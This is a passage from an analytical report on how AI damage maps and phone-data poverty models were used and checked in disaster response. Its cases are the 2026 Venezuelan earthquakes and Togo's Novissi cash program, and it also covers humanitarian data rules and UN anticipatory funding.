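The researchers also ran a model that sorted roads into clear, partly affected and fully affected. It processed about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports, from later conversations with practitioners, that when the model flagged damage on a road, they inspected it at once because they needed to know whether their vehicles could get through. They largely ignored the "clear" labels, which covered most of the roads.

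The practitioners also found false flags much easier to tolerate than missed damage. But missed damage is among the roads labeled clear, where they were not looking, and the model's test results suggest there could be a lot of it. On images from other disasters, the model had an F1 score of 0.912 for clear roads and 0.263 for fully affected ones. It was close to useless for partly affected roads, such as those with scattered debris or standing water, with a score of 0.005.

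A driver who ignores a "clear" label and watches the road for fallen trees loses very little. The label does harm when someone relies on it to plan a route or to decide that a neighborhood with no flags needs no visit, which would be automation bias. The finding comes from conversations, and the researchers did not count how often practitioners ignored the label or relied on it.

Practitioners could not name a sufficient level of accuracy, but they were willing to accept more errors if the results came earlier, when they knew least about the roads. This is a sensible way to use a rough map, provided someone eventually checks the places it left unmarked.

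### The damaged buildings that nobody checks

Suppose an earthquake damages 5 percent of a city's 30,000 buildings, or 1,500. A model flags 80 percent of the damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Reviewers who check only the flagged buildings would miss 300 damaged ones.

| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,425 | 2,625 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 27,075 | 27,375 |
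| Total | 1,500 | 28,500 | 30,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, so checking them is well worth the effort. A perfect reviewer would remove all 1,425 false flags, leaving only buildings that are really damaged. But the map would still omit 300 damaged buildings, a fifth of the total, because the reviewer is shown only the flagged ones.

She could also check a random sample of the buildings that the model did not flag. About 1.1 percent of these are damaged, so a sample of 1,000 should turn up about 11. If each building takes 10 seconds, the options compare as follows:

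| What the reviewer checks | Buildings | Damaged buildings found | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged buildings only | 2,625 | 1,200 | 7 hours |
| Flagged buildings and a random 1,000 of the rest | 3,625 | About 1,211 | 10 hours |
| Every building | 30,000 | 1,500 | 83 hours |

The sample is more useful for estimating how many damaged buildings the model missed than for finding them, since three hours' work found only 11 more. Finding 11 in a sample of 1,000 implies that the model missed about 300 across the city, with a 95 percent range of roughly 150 to 540. Without a sample, the reviewer could not tell whether the map had missed 300 buildings or 3,000.

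Sampling by district would also help search teams decide where to look again. Suppose 200 of the 300 missed buildings stand in one district, among 3,000 unflagged buildings of a type the model handles badly. A random sample of 100 of those buildings should include about seven damaged ones, while a sample of 100 unflagged buildings elsewhere would probably include one or none. The reviewer would have a good reason to send someone to that district.

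All of this assumes that the reviewer can recognize damage in the image. If a building has collapsed in a way that the image doesn't show, she will make the same mistake as the model. Somebody then has to visit the sampled buildings or photograph them from a lower angle.

### Several maps of the Venezuelan earthquakes

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela within about 40 seconds of each other shortly after 6 p.m. on June 24, 2026. DG ECHO (2026), the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, reported 4,829 deaths as of July 15. Several organizations mapped the damage in the coastal state of La Guaira, which was hit hardest, and their counts were very different.

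The figure that drew the most attention was NASA's release of an estimate that the Venezuela earthquakes might have damaged or destroyed 58,000 buildings, which CBS News reported six days after the earthquakes (*Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors*, 2026). Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek made the estimate from European radar data (Pandey, *Satellite Data*, 2026). They called it a preliminary assessment of abrupt surface change "consistent with damage" and warned that nobody had verified it on the ground, according to RSOE EDIS, a disaster news service. According to the same report, the Venezuelan authorities had by then counted 855 damaged buildings, including 189 total collapses.

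Microsoft's lab used photographs and covered a much smaller area. Sanchez (2026) reported on June 26, in *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela*, that the lab had analyzed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar. This figure counts every building the model examined, whether or not it found damage. Microsoft released its labels under an open license through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN data-sharing website, so other organizations could combine them with their own.

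The European Union's mapping service, Copernicus, makes detailed maps of selected places. EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* says the service was mapping 13 areas. As of June 26, it had marked 890 affected structures and 42 blocked or interrupted roads in one part of the town of Caraballeda. The service had delivered 25 damage maps by July 2, according to DG ECHO's *Venezuela* (2026), and 33 by July 15.

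The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity whose volunteers make open maps for aid work, ran its model, fAIr, on photographs of six areas. HOT's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* gives the results by building. UN-SPIDER, a UN program that helps countries use satellite data in disasters, also distributed a map by Wuhan University. UN-SPIDER's *Supporting the International Response* gives the map's counts for the Capital District, which contains much of Caracas.

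| Source of the count | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar estimate released by NASA | Northern Venezuela | More than 58,000 buildings likely damaged or destroyed |
| Copernicus | Part of Caraballeda | 890 affected structures |
| fAIr, HOT's model | Six areas with 220,350 buildings | 821 destroyed, 2,839 with major damage, 18,409 with minor damage |
| Wuhan University | 8,505 buildings in the Capital District | 2,194 damaged |
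| Venezuelan authorities, June 29 | National | 855 damaged, including 189 collapses |
| Official and UN reports, July 2 | National | 1,520 destroyed or unsafe |

The figures differ partly because the radar estimate covers a far larger area than the others and can include light damage, while the first official count probably left out many buildings that inspectors had not reached. *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), by the humanitarian analysis organization ACAPS, advises readers to treat the satellite figures as a range and to have more confidence where different sources agree.

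That advice is useful for drawing up a budget, but a search team needs to know which building to go to. In Caracas the sources did not agree on whether there was any damage. The radar method detected none in the area that HOT mapped, while fAIr labeled 13,827 of 157,252 buildings there as damaged, most of them lightly. Wuhan University's map marked about a quarter of the buildings it covered. A likely reason, according to HOT, is that much of the damage was inside buildings, or in ground floors that had given way beneath an intact roof, and a picture taken from directly overhead shows neither. HOT therefore offered its Caracas map only as "a screening aid for human review."

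The disagreement in Caraballeda is smaller but harder to explain. Copernicus marked 890 affected structures in one part of the town, while fAIr labeled about half as many buildings as damaged (434 of 5,366) across HOT's whole Caraballeda area. The boundaries may differ, and the Copernicus scale includes "possibly damaged" buildings, which could account for some of the gap.

Radar can also make a badly damaged place look safe. UN-SPIDER passed on a warning that the center of Valencia, a Venezuelan city west of Caracas, might have severe damage that appeared low because of the way radar responds to rubble. Other places lacked images from after the earthquakes. In *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a discussion on the OpenStreetMap forum, a contributor checked 46 such places and found that 17 still had none. A town without images gets no damage labels, so readers may mistake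 it for an undamaged town. Mapmakers can prevent this by shading the areas they have not assessed.

### What 600 volunteers could and could not check

HOT treated agreement between different methods as a sign of reliability. It divided the map into hexagons of about 2,000 square meters and recorded which of up to three sources had found damage in each: fAIr, Microsoft's model and the radar estimate. It then asked volunteers to check the results in MapSwipe, an app that shows people satellite images and asks a simple question about them. HOT's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 volunteers took part in four days.

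HOT's *Validated damage areas* describes how several volunteers looked at each area and marked it "damaged" or "not sure." If more than half chose "damaged," HOT accepted the area as confirmed damage. Otherwise, including after a tie, the area stayed "uncertain." HOT left the radar estimate out of this stage because volunteers could not confirm a radar change by looking at a photograph.

Under this arrangement, volunteers could confirm damage but not rule it out. A volunteer who saw a street of intact houses had no way to record that, and her vote went into the same category as a vote on a blurred image, though a search coordinator would want to treat the two areas very differently. The volunteers also saw only areas that fAIr or Microsoft's model had flagged, so they could not catch damage the models had missed, like the reviewer in the example above who never sees the 300 missed buildings.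 HOT could have added a "no damage" button and mixed some random unflagged areas into the same queue, which would have been little extra work with 600 people available.

HOT also acknowledged that many people can be wrong together, that conflicting votes are hard to turn into a decision, and that remote checking gives an incomplete picture until someone combines it with field data. It called its labels for individual buildings advisory and considered the results for neighborhoods more reliable.

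Most of the checking came too late for the first 72 hours, which ended on the evening of June 27:

| Date | What was available |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Radar data for the estimate that NASA later released |
| June 26–27 | The photographs that HOT used for Caracas and the La Guaira coast |
| June 26 | Press report of Microsoft's map of Catia La Mar |
| June 28 | HOT's first damage labels, for five areas |
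| July 2 | Volunteer checks complete in one of those areas, under way in three and not begun in one |

The town of La Guaira was the only area checked completely. Volunteers could not have started much sooner because the photographs arrived late, but HOT could have changed the order of the work. Caracas had by far the most buildings, and its damage was the hardest to see from above, so an hour of volunteers' time probably achieved less there than in the coastal towns.

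### An expert before and after the model

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite center, uses fewer people and involves them earlier. It relies on SKAI, an open-source tool that Google Research developed with the World Food Programme. An expert first labels example buildings from the current disaster as damaged or undamaged. The model learns from these examples and labels the rest. An expert corrects the output before the center releases it.

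The expert's labeled examples address a weakness of models that learn only from past disasters. fAIr's damage model, for instance, was trained on images of earlier disasters, and Venezuelan apartment blocks may not look like the buildings in those images. Labeling also makes the expert look at some buildings before any model has flagged them. If she picks a few hundred of these at random and keeps them out of the training data, she can use them to estimate how many damaged buildings the model misses.

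The expert's corrections before release protect users from the kind of failure that occurred at Dekle Beach, but they delay the map, and one tired analyst can hold up everything. The expert may also spend her time removing false flags, which are easy to see on a map, and overlook damaged buildings that the AI didn't flag.

Organizations could combine the two approaches by publishing a map of badly damaged neighborhoods within hours, clearly marked as unchecked, and holding back labels for individual buildings until an expert has corrected them. Coordinators can use the rough map to decide which town gets the next rescue team. Families still need an inspector to tell them whether their home is safe to sleep in.

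Users also need to know what a check involved. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters, through which space agencies share images after disasters, lists a product called "AI generated, Human validated building damages" on its page *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026). Many people would take this to mean that someone had checked the whole map. If the checkers saw only flagged areas, as HOT's volunteers did, the label should include that.

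### What people found on the ground

No published survey appears to have compared any of the Venezuelan maps with building-by-building inspections, so their error rates are unknown. Only much rougher comparisons are available. In July, according to BBC News Mundo's *Satellite map shows scale of destruction in La Guaira* (2026), experts on the ground described conditions consistent with the radar map but said it was poor at separating minor from severe damage. That distinction matters to search teams because people are much more likely to be trapped in a collapsed building than in a cracked one.

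The clearest correction was to the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) estimate of earthquake debris. On June 29, UNDP used satellite images, AI, building outlines and engineering assumptions to estimate that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that better images and field checks had raised the figure to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July. UNDP had warned from the start that inspectors needed to validate the estimate. The correction does not show how many buildings the AI missed, since engineers may also have changed their assumptions about how much rubble each building produces.

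Field checks can miss a damage map's errors when responders use the map to choose where to check. In early July, UNDP and the government began flying drones over the areas that the first assessment had ranked as priorities. This was a reasonable use of scarce drones, but they would not have flown over a badly damaged town that the assessment had ranked too low. Even a few flights over randomly chosen places outside the priority areas would have tested the ranking.

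Comparisons with ground inspections matter for the drone models too. People labeled the Florida system's training images from overhead pictures, and Manzini and colleagues note that earlier research found inconsistencies between such labels and ground inspections. A reviewer who compares the model's output with the same picture is checking whether the output matches the damage visible there, but the building's actual condition may differ.

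### Whether the maps changed where rescuers went

Several organizations say their maps helped, but none describes a rescue team that changed its destination because of a damage label. UN-SPIDER says satellite data helped humanitarian organizations set priorities and allocate resources, and it lists the UN teams and agencies that received the data, but it gives no example of a decision. Sanchez's headline presents Microsoft's map as a tool for rescuing the missing, but analyzing 29,000 buildings is not evidence that a rescuer used the map.

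The most specific claim about the first hours comes from the Pacific Disaster Center's *Case Study—Venezuela M7.2 and M7.5 Twin Earthquakes*, which says the center's assessments helped rank the hardest-hit areas while reports from the ground were still hours away. The assessments estimated which hospitals, airports and other facilities the shaking had exposed to damage, and they did not depend on labeled images of buildings. The center is describing its own success, but the timing is plausible because such estimates don't have to wait for a satellite or a clear sky.

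The evidence is better for later recovery work. UNDP reports that its assessment guided where engineering teams went, which towns came first in the government's recovery plans, and how much rubble the debris plan had to cover. People had weeks to make these decisions and could correct the figures as they went.

The search for survivors ended much sooner. DG ECHO's two maps show an official total of 6,461 people rescued on July 2 and 6,462 on July 15. HOT's volunteers had finished checking only one area by July 2. ACAPS reports that the initial response relied heavily on community networks and volunteers, many of whom would have known which buildings had fallen because they lived beside them. Local people often lacked heavy machinery to lift the concrete. A damage map could have helped whoever was deciding where to send the machines, but it would have needed to reach them in the first two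 or three days, before most of the human checks were done.

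## Choosing who receives aid by algorithm

Cash can still help people weeks after a disaster, so officials choosing recipients have far longer to decide than a warning officer or a rescue team. But they also have many more decisions to make, since a list may cover hundreds of thousands of applicants. Poverty is also harder for a reviewer to recognize from a file than a collapsed roof is from a photograph.

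### How Togo's Novissi program ranked people

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched the Novissi cash program in April 2020, after its first COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes, and the most recent census, from 2011, had no data on poverty. The voter registry listed occupations, so the government began by paying informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received $20 to $22.50 a month for three months.

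Later that year the government set out to reach poor people in the countryside. Its partner was GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that gives cash to people in poverty. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this phase. It used one model to choose places and another to choose people:

1. A model that had learned from household surveys in neighboring countries used satellite images to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometer square of Togo.
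2. The researchers averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The government made the 100 poorest eligible.
3. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who appeared to live in those cantons and asked 8,915 of them about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each person consumed per day, a method called a proxy means test.
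4. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The researchers turned each subscriber's records into as many as 1,042 measures, such as the number of contacts and the places where the person made calls.
5. A second model learned which patterns of phone use went with low consumption, and then estimated the consumption of every subscriber on the network.
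6. People applied by phone, using a voter ID from an eligible canton. The program had enough money for 29 percent of them and paid those whom the model ranked poorest.

The phone survey took two weeks, and the rural payments began in November. To avoid spreading the virus, the government designed the whole process to work without face-to-face contact, so a score determined each person's eligibility without an official meeting them.

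### How many of the poorest it missed

Aiken and colleagues tested the method by estimating how many of the poorest 29 percent it would have wrongly excluded. They compared the method with other rules the government could have used in the rural program, then simulated a national program.

| Method | Poorest people excluded, rural program | Poorest people excluded, simulated national program |
|---|---|---|
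| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Full social registry with a proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |

Among 1,000 phone users in the rural cantons, the poorest 29 percent would be 290 people. The phone-based method would pay 136 of them, along with 154 people outside that group. Sending the money to the poorest prefectures instead would reach 113 of the 290, and sending it to the poorest cantons would reach 96. The paper reports that, across the two programs, the phone-based method made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than geographic targeting.

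The phone-based method made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than a full social registry with recent information on every household would have made, depending on how officials scored the households. This comparison somewhat overstates the registry's accuracy, because the researchers built and tested its best scoring formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate with age. Togo had no registry in 2020 and no time to build one, so the comparison mainly shows what a country could gain by building one before a crisis.

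A much simpler rule, paying farm workers first, would have excluded slightly fewer poor people in the national program than machine learning did. Officials and the public can read such a rule in full, which they can't do with a model that weighs a thousand measures of phone use. But the researchers knew from a recent survey which occupation was poorest, and the phone-based method was better in the rural cantons.

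All the rural figures depend on the proxy means test, because the phone survey did not measure consumption directly. The test explains only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally, so some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the test. The budget also excluded many poor people, and the evaluation does not count these exclusions as errors. About 76 percent of those surveyed were below the international poverty line, but the program could pay just 29 percent, so even a perfect reviewer could only have changed which poor people received the money.

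The model also needed recent data. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the test with a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of payments that reached the poorest fell by 10 to 14 percent. That loss is nearly as large as the gain over geographic targeting. An agency that trains a model two years before a disaster may therefore do little better than if it paid everyone in the poorest districts.

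### The people without a score

Many people dropped out before the model could rank them, or never entered the process. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many got past each requirement:

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Have a voter ID | 83–98% of adults |
| Have access to a phone | 50–85%, depending on the area and on whether one counts people or households |
| Have used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of registrants |
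| Try to register | 35–46% |
| Complete the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Be correctly ranked among the poorest | 47% of the poorest |

The same person may fail several of these requirements, so multiplying all the rows would exaggerate the total loss. The two registration rows can be multiplied because they are successive steps, and they imply that only about three in ten voters in the eligible cantons completed a registration, which took four attempts on average. An official who reviewed every score would have seen nothing about the other seven in ten. Some of them may not have wanted the money, but others may not have heard of the program or been able to read the phone menu.

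The model did better among poor people who had a voter ID and managed to register, correctly selecting 61 percent of them. More people joined as the program continued. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that 485,977 SIM cards were registered between November 2020 and August 2021. People could register on a borrowed phone if they had their own SIM card and voter ID, which helped some who owned no phone.

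Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically exclude women more often than men, and that differences by ethnicity, religion and age were small. Geographic targeting produced the largest disparities. But their analysis covered only households with an active phone number. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women owned a phone in 2018–2019, compared with 71 percent of men, so the program could reach far fewer women even if the model ranked men and women equally well.

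Missing data can be a sign of need. In the national survey, households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. Among households that gave a number, those that researchers could not match to phone records were poorer than those they could match. A program that pays only people with a score therefore tends to leave out people who need the money more.

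The same thing happens to whole areas. Suppose a flood leaves 1,000 households needing help in one district and 1,500 in another. If reports cover 90 percent of the first district's cases and 40 percent of the second's, a dashboard shows 900 cases in the first and 600 in the second, and the worse-hit district ranks lower. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) describes this problem in forecasting tools that combined reports of conflict, displacement and hunger. In several cases the areas with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, and their risk scores were too low. Analysts responded by marking such areas for closer review. The admission is more credible because Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that builds these tools.

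Better algorithms can't fully solve this. Much of the data AI systems learn from was never designed for humanitarian use, as Haas (2025) points out in *How AI learns, and what it misses*. Phone companies, for example, keep records to bill their customers, and people who rarely make calls leave little trace. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that models trained on Togo's phone records performed differently from one region to another. An agency can at least publish the share of each district's population that has a score, so that officials can tell a low estimate of need from missing data.

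### Newer programs after hurricanes and floods

Novissi targeted the poorest people, but after a hurricane or flood an agency also has to know who suffered damage. GiveDirectly has used both criteria in the United States. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, it identified affected areas using damage assessments from Google's SKAI, which UNOSAT also uses. It then offered $700 to people there who used Providers, an app for managing food stamp payments. According to Communications of the ACM, 900 of about 3,500 eligible people had accepted by October 2022, and some others may have thought the unexpected offer was a scam.

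This design avoids much of the guesswork about individuals, because officials have already checked the incomes of people on food stamps. But it leaves out poor people who don't claim benefits or don't use the app. In 2024, GiveDirectly again used a Google tool to find places with both poverty and damage from Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 1,000 households would receive $1,000 in the first round, about two weeks after Milton. GiveDirectly's *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors* (2024) put the final total at 1,636 families.

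The charity's flood program in Kogi State, Nigeria, offers a closer look at what human checks can do. NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* presents it, along with similar work in Bangladesh, as an example of AI helping people before a disaster. Google's models forecast the floods, and GiveDirectly sent money when the forecast showed water covering at least 20 percent of a community's area. People had to enroll beforehand, and staff then checked who they were. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

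| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled by phone in two weeks | 38,000 |
| Said they lived in one of the six eligible wards | 18,000 |
| Answered a call from staff | 15,000 |
| Passed the phone check | About 5,000 |
| Went on to the in-person check because staff could not reach them by phone | 3,000 |
| Confirmed in person and paid | About 4,600 |

On the phone, staff asked questions that a local person could answer, such as the name of a clan leader or the nearest hospital. In the field, they worked with community leaders. The in-person stage removed about 3,400 of the 8,000 people who had reached it. Some had admitted to living elsewhere. Others were removed because community leaders didn't know them or because staff couldn't find them after five calls and two visits. Some of these people may have been eligible.

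The checks also delayed some payments. GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people $105 each between August 29 and October 6, before the flood peaked on October 21. In two wards it paused payments to sort out identity problems, and another 1,400 people received their money on October 24, three days after the peak. They could still use it to recover, but not to move their children or food to safety before the peak. GiveDirectly does not report how many wrong payments the pause prevented, so we can't tell whether it was worth the delay. Checking identities before the rainy season would have avoided the choice between checking and paying on time.

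The evidence on results is weaker than the evidence on process. GiveDirectly reports that independent evaluations confirmed its choice of 53 communities, all of which flooded. This shows that it chose places at risk, but not how many flooded communities it left out. It also reports that recipients' weekly income more than doubled and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97 to 7 percent after a second payment of $210. These figures compare the same people before and after aid, but people also recover from floods without it. A comparison with similar people who received no cash would show how much the money contributed.

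In July 2026 GiveDirectly added a franker account of the program's drawbacks to the same page, acknowledging that remote targeting "shifts where the human effort goes; it doesn't remove it" and recommending it only as a supplement to work on the ground.

### What can replace a check on every name

About 154,000 people registered for the rural phase of Novissi that Aiken and colleagues studied, and the budget meant turning down roughly 110,000 of them. A 40-minute interview with each rejected applicant, the length of the phone survey, would have taken 100 interviewers 91 working days at eight hours a day. Reviewing only the files would have been quicker but of little use. Officials would have needed new information, because a list of call times and mobile payments doesn't show whether a family has enough to eat.

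Checking a random sample takes much less time. If 29 percent of registrants belonged to the poorest group and the model missed 39 percent of these, about 17,000 people would have been wrongly turned down, or one in six of all refusals. A random sample of 500 refused applicants should then include about 80 of these people. Twenty interviewers could interview the sample in about two days. As with a sample of unflagged buildings, this would correct few of the errors, but officials could then estimate the total at between 14,000 and 21,000. If most of the 80 came from one region, officials could raise the cutoff there before the next payment.

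Community validation uses information that phone records don't contain. Neighbors often know who has lost a job, who is supporting an orphaned niece and who no longer lives in the village. Community leaders in Kogi helped GiveDirectly remove people who had falsely claimed to live there. But leaders can favor relatives, and they may not know someone who arrived last month after fleeing another flood. An agency can reduce both risks by asking several people separately and by letting applicants prove residence another way when the leaders don't recognize them.

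Appeals let people correct errors about themselves, but only if they know that the agency turned them down and why. GiveDirectly acknowledges that leaving people out without an explanation damages trust, and is still working on ways to make sure they understand why it did not select them. Appeals also tend to favor confident people with a working phone, who were less likely to have trouble registering.

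Appeals also need funding. Novissi's rural budget of about $4 million would have given each recipient roughly $89. Setting aside 5 percent for appeals would have paid for about 2,200 people, or one in eight of the estimated 17,000. Without a reserve, an official who grants an appeal has to take the money from someone else or wait for new funds.

None of these measures helps people who can't apply by phone. In Kogi, the 3,000 people who missed their calls received visits, but all of them had enrolled by phone first. Staff there also heard of residents climbing trees to get a signal. GiveDirectly concedes that its model may exclude people without phones, who are likely to be among the poorest. A second route would let them register in person through a clinic, a school or a local charity, with part of the budget reserved for them. In Togo, this would have meant some face-to-face contact during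 a pandemic, but an outdoor registration desk would have carried less risk than interviewing every household at home.

### What humanitarian data rules ask

Three sets of rules now apply to a program like Novissi, all introduced or revised since its rural phase began. The most detailed is the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, whose latest edition includes Marelli's (2024) chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*. UN agencies and charities share the Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), which describes its principles as guidance and not a "compliance standard." The UN system adopted *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2022 for its own organizations. A national government like Togo's would answer mainly to its own law, but the rules are a useful test of what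 an aid agency could do in the same position.

An organization needs a lawful basis to use personal data. Consent is a poor basis when refusing means going without food, and the handbook notes that people in a crisis may have little real choice. It allows other grounds, including the public interest and a person's vital interests, such as life and health. Aiken and colleagues obtained consent from the people they surveyed before linking their answers to phone records. But their model estimated the wealth of every subscriber on a network with more than five million active SIM cards, and nobody could have asked all of them in a few weeks. A government could reasonably rely on the public interest for emergency relief, and could settle this in days if the phone companies had already agreed to the terms. The handbook warns that vital interest may not cover later work to improve the model.

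Data collected for one purpose should be used for another only if the two are compatible. Under the handbook, compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and what safeguards exist. Phone records are problematic on nearly all of these points. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists what Togo's mobile-money records contain, including who paid whom, when, how much, and the balance in both accounts. Customers would hardly expect an aid program to read these, although receiving money is much less harmful than losing it. In the handbook's example, aid groups may not use phone records without consent to identify possible carriers of a disease if the authorities could then restrict those people's movements. During a pandemic, a government could have used the same records to choose aid recipients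 or to identify possible carriers.

The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers, but they acknowledge that someone could still identify some of the people. A contract can set a deletion date and forbid other uses, but pressure in the field can override these limits. In one example in the inter-agency guidance, an armed group demands monthly lists of aid recipients. After assessing the risks, the agencies decide to share the data to keep their access to the area and protect their staff.

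**Impact assessment.** Before choosing to use AI, an organization should work out who could be harmed, how badly and how likely, and then change the design accordingly. It should also consider not using AI at all, which the handbook calls the "zero option." For Novissi, an ethics committee at the University of California, Berkeley, approved the data-handling plan, and the researchers later published their study of errors and fairness. An impact assessment would also have to cover people without phones. A team would struggle to do a good assessment from scratch in a few days, but it could update an existing one in that time.

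People should know that a system is judging them, roughly how it works, what could go wrong and how to get a human review. Togo advertised Novissi by radio, text message and field teams, so it had the means to tell them. Explaining an individual score is harder. The model used places, calls at night, and data and mobile money use, but telling a farmer that she made the wrong number of night calls would not help her judge whether the decision was fair. It might also lead people to change their phone habits to get paid. It would be more useful to tell her that the program had estimated her income from phone records, that the estimate could be wrong, and which number to call about it.

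The handbook says that no automated decision should exclude someone from aid without human intervention, and that a person should make the final decision whenever an AI output could harm someone. The reviewer must be able to examine the facts afresh and reach a different conclusion. The inter-agency guidance is less strict and allows automated decisions under conditions set by the law that applies to the organization. The UN principles say that people should remain able to override a system, and that organizations should not leave decisions that affect fundamental rights to AI.

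Novissi could easily have met this duty for cantons, since an official can read a list of 397 in an afternoon and question any that look wrong. The handbook specifically calls for such a check when AI favors one region over another. As the 91 working days of interviews show, no agency could meet the handbook's standard for individuals within days. An agency could offer a full review to anyone who asked, but the handbook questions whether a right to request one is enough, and acknowledges that the answer may undermine the case for using the technology.

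Much of the work can come before the disaster:

| Duty | Before the disaster | In the first days |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Agree on it with phone companies and regulators | Confirm that this emergency fits the agreement |
| Purpose limits | Put permitted uses and deletion dates in contracts | Record every request for another use |
| Impact assessment | Test the model and plan a route for people without phones | Update it for the area and the hazard |
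| Explanation | Write, translate and try out the messages | Send a reason and a contact with every refusal |
| Human intervention | Train reviewers and set aside money for appeals | Check the list of places and a sample of refusals, then hear appeals |

Few responses have prepared this much. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), reports that aid workers in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the actions in the inter-agency guidance. The most common is an agreement on how organizations share information. Such an agreement is a sensible start, which the guidance recommends for new emergencies, but it doesn't give people rejected by an algorithm a person to complain to. The Centre's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* brought OCHA's minimum standard for its own offices into line with the UN Secretariat's 2024 privacy policy.

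### Whether to use such tools at all

In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Jeannie Annan (2026), who leads research at the International Rescue Committee, argues that aid organizations should be among AI's strongest advocates. She points out that aid has shrunk by 25 percent since 2024, while almost 260 million people need it. If a tool can reach more of them with the same money, refusing to use it also harms people, and they are harder to see than the people a faulty model rejects. Togo's experience supports her argument, because without the model the government would probably have paid everyone in the poorest districts and missed more of the poorest people. Waiting for a full registry would have made the selection more accurate, but people had already lost their incomes because of lockdowns.

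Annan also accepts that people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors. Her organization spent six months testing an AI assistant that answers refugees' questions, and it still failed about one time in four. Staff therefore reviewed every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model, yet they reported working about 70 percent faster. They could review responses this way because a trained person can judge a written answer by reading it, but a poverty score gives a reviewer much less to judge.

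Shrinking budgets are also a reason for caution. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity." Agencies adopt it because they are short of money and staff, so they are also likely to lack the staff to hear appeals or visit people without phones. If an agency saves money through automation but doesn't pay for these checks, some of the savings come from leaving people out.

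Mukesh Kapila, a former UN humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, accepts in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) that AI can make aid delivery more efficient, but argues that nobody can code it to make moral choices. This is a strong objection to letting a model decide who counts as in need, or whether a widow should come before a family with five children. The objection is weaker if the model only estimates income, and people have already decided that the poorest should come first and remain answerable for that decision.

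In Togo, people made several such decisions. The government chose to pay the poorest people, who were not necessarily those hurt most by the lockdowns, and to pay individuals rather than households. The researchers made another decision when they chose a formula to compare targeting with sharing the $4 million equally, at about $26 per registrant. In this formula, which came from earlier research, the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a person's consumption, so a dollar for someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as a dollar for someone living on $2. They concluded that targeting would do more good. Many people would give the poorer person priority, but they might disagree about how much. Before a disaster, officials can publicly debate how much priority to give, and whether to require a phone in a place where only a third of rural women own one.

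## Nepal's flood trigger and the official who can stop it

In anticipatory action, aid agencies can also choose what will trigger a payment months before a flood, when they have time to argue about it. In Nepal, the UN left one decision for the day itself, when an official could stop a payment that had been triggered.

### How the UN's emergency fund pays on a forecast

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) pays for urgent aid in sudden and worsening crises. Most of its grants are discretionary, so somebody decides on each one after the disaster. For anticipatory action, CERF describes a different process:

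1. The UN's most senior official in a country asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads the UN's humanitarian work, for a plan called a framework.
2. UN agencies, the government and other partners agree on the trigger, the activities, the money and a way of learning from the results.
3. The coordinator endorses the framework, at first for two years.
4. When a forecast or measurement reaches the trigger, an automated process allocates the money to projects that CERF has already approved.

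In November 2025, this process allocated $6 million to the Philippines within two minutes of an alert about an approaching super typhoon.

CERF had by then committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries, covering an estimated 5.6 million people, although its partners were still writing or revising some of the frameworks (CERF, 2025). It had paid out $147 million since 2020 and supplied about half of the world's prearranged money for anticipatory action in 2024.

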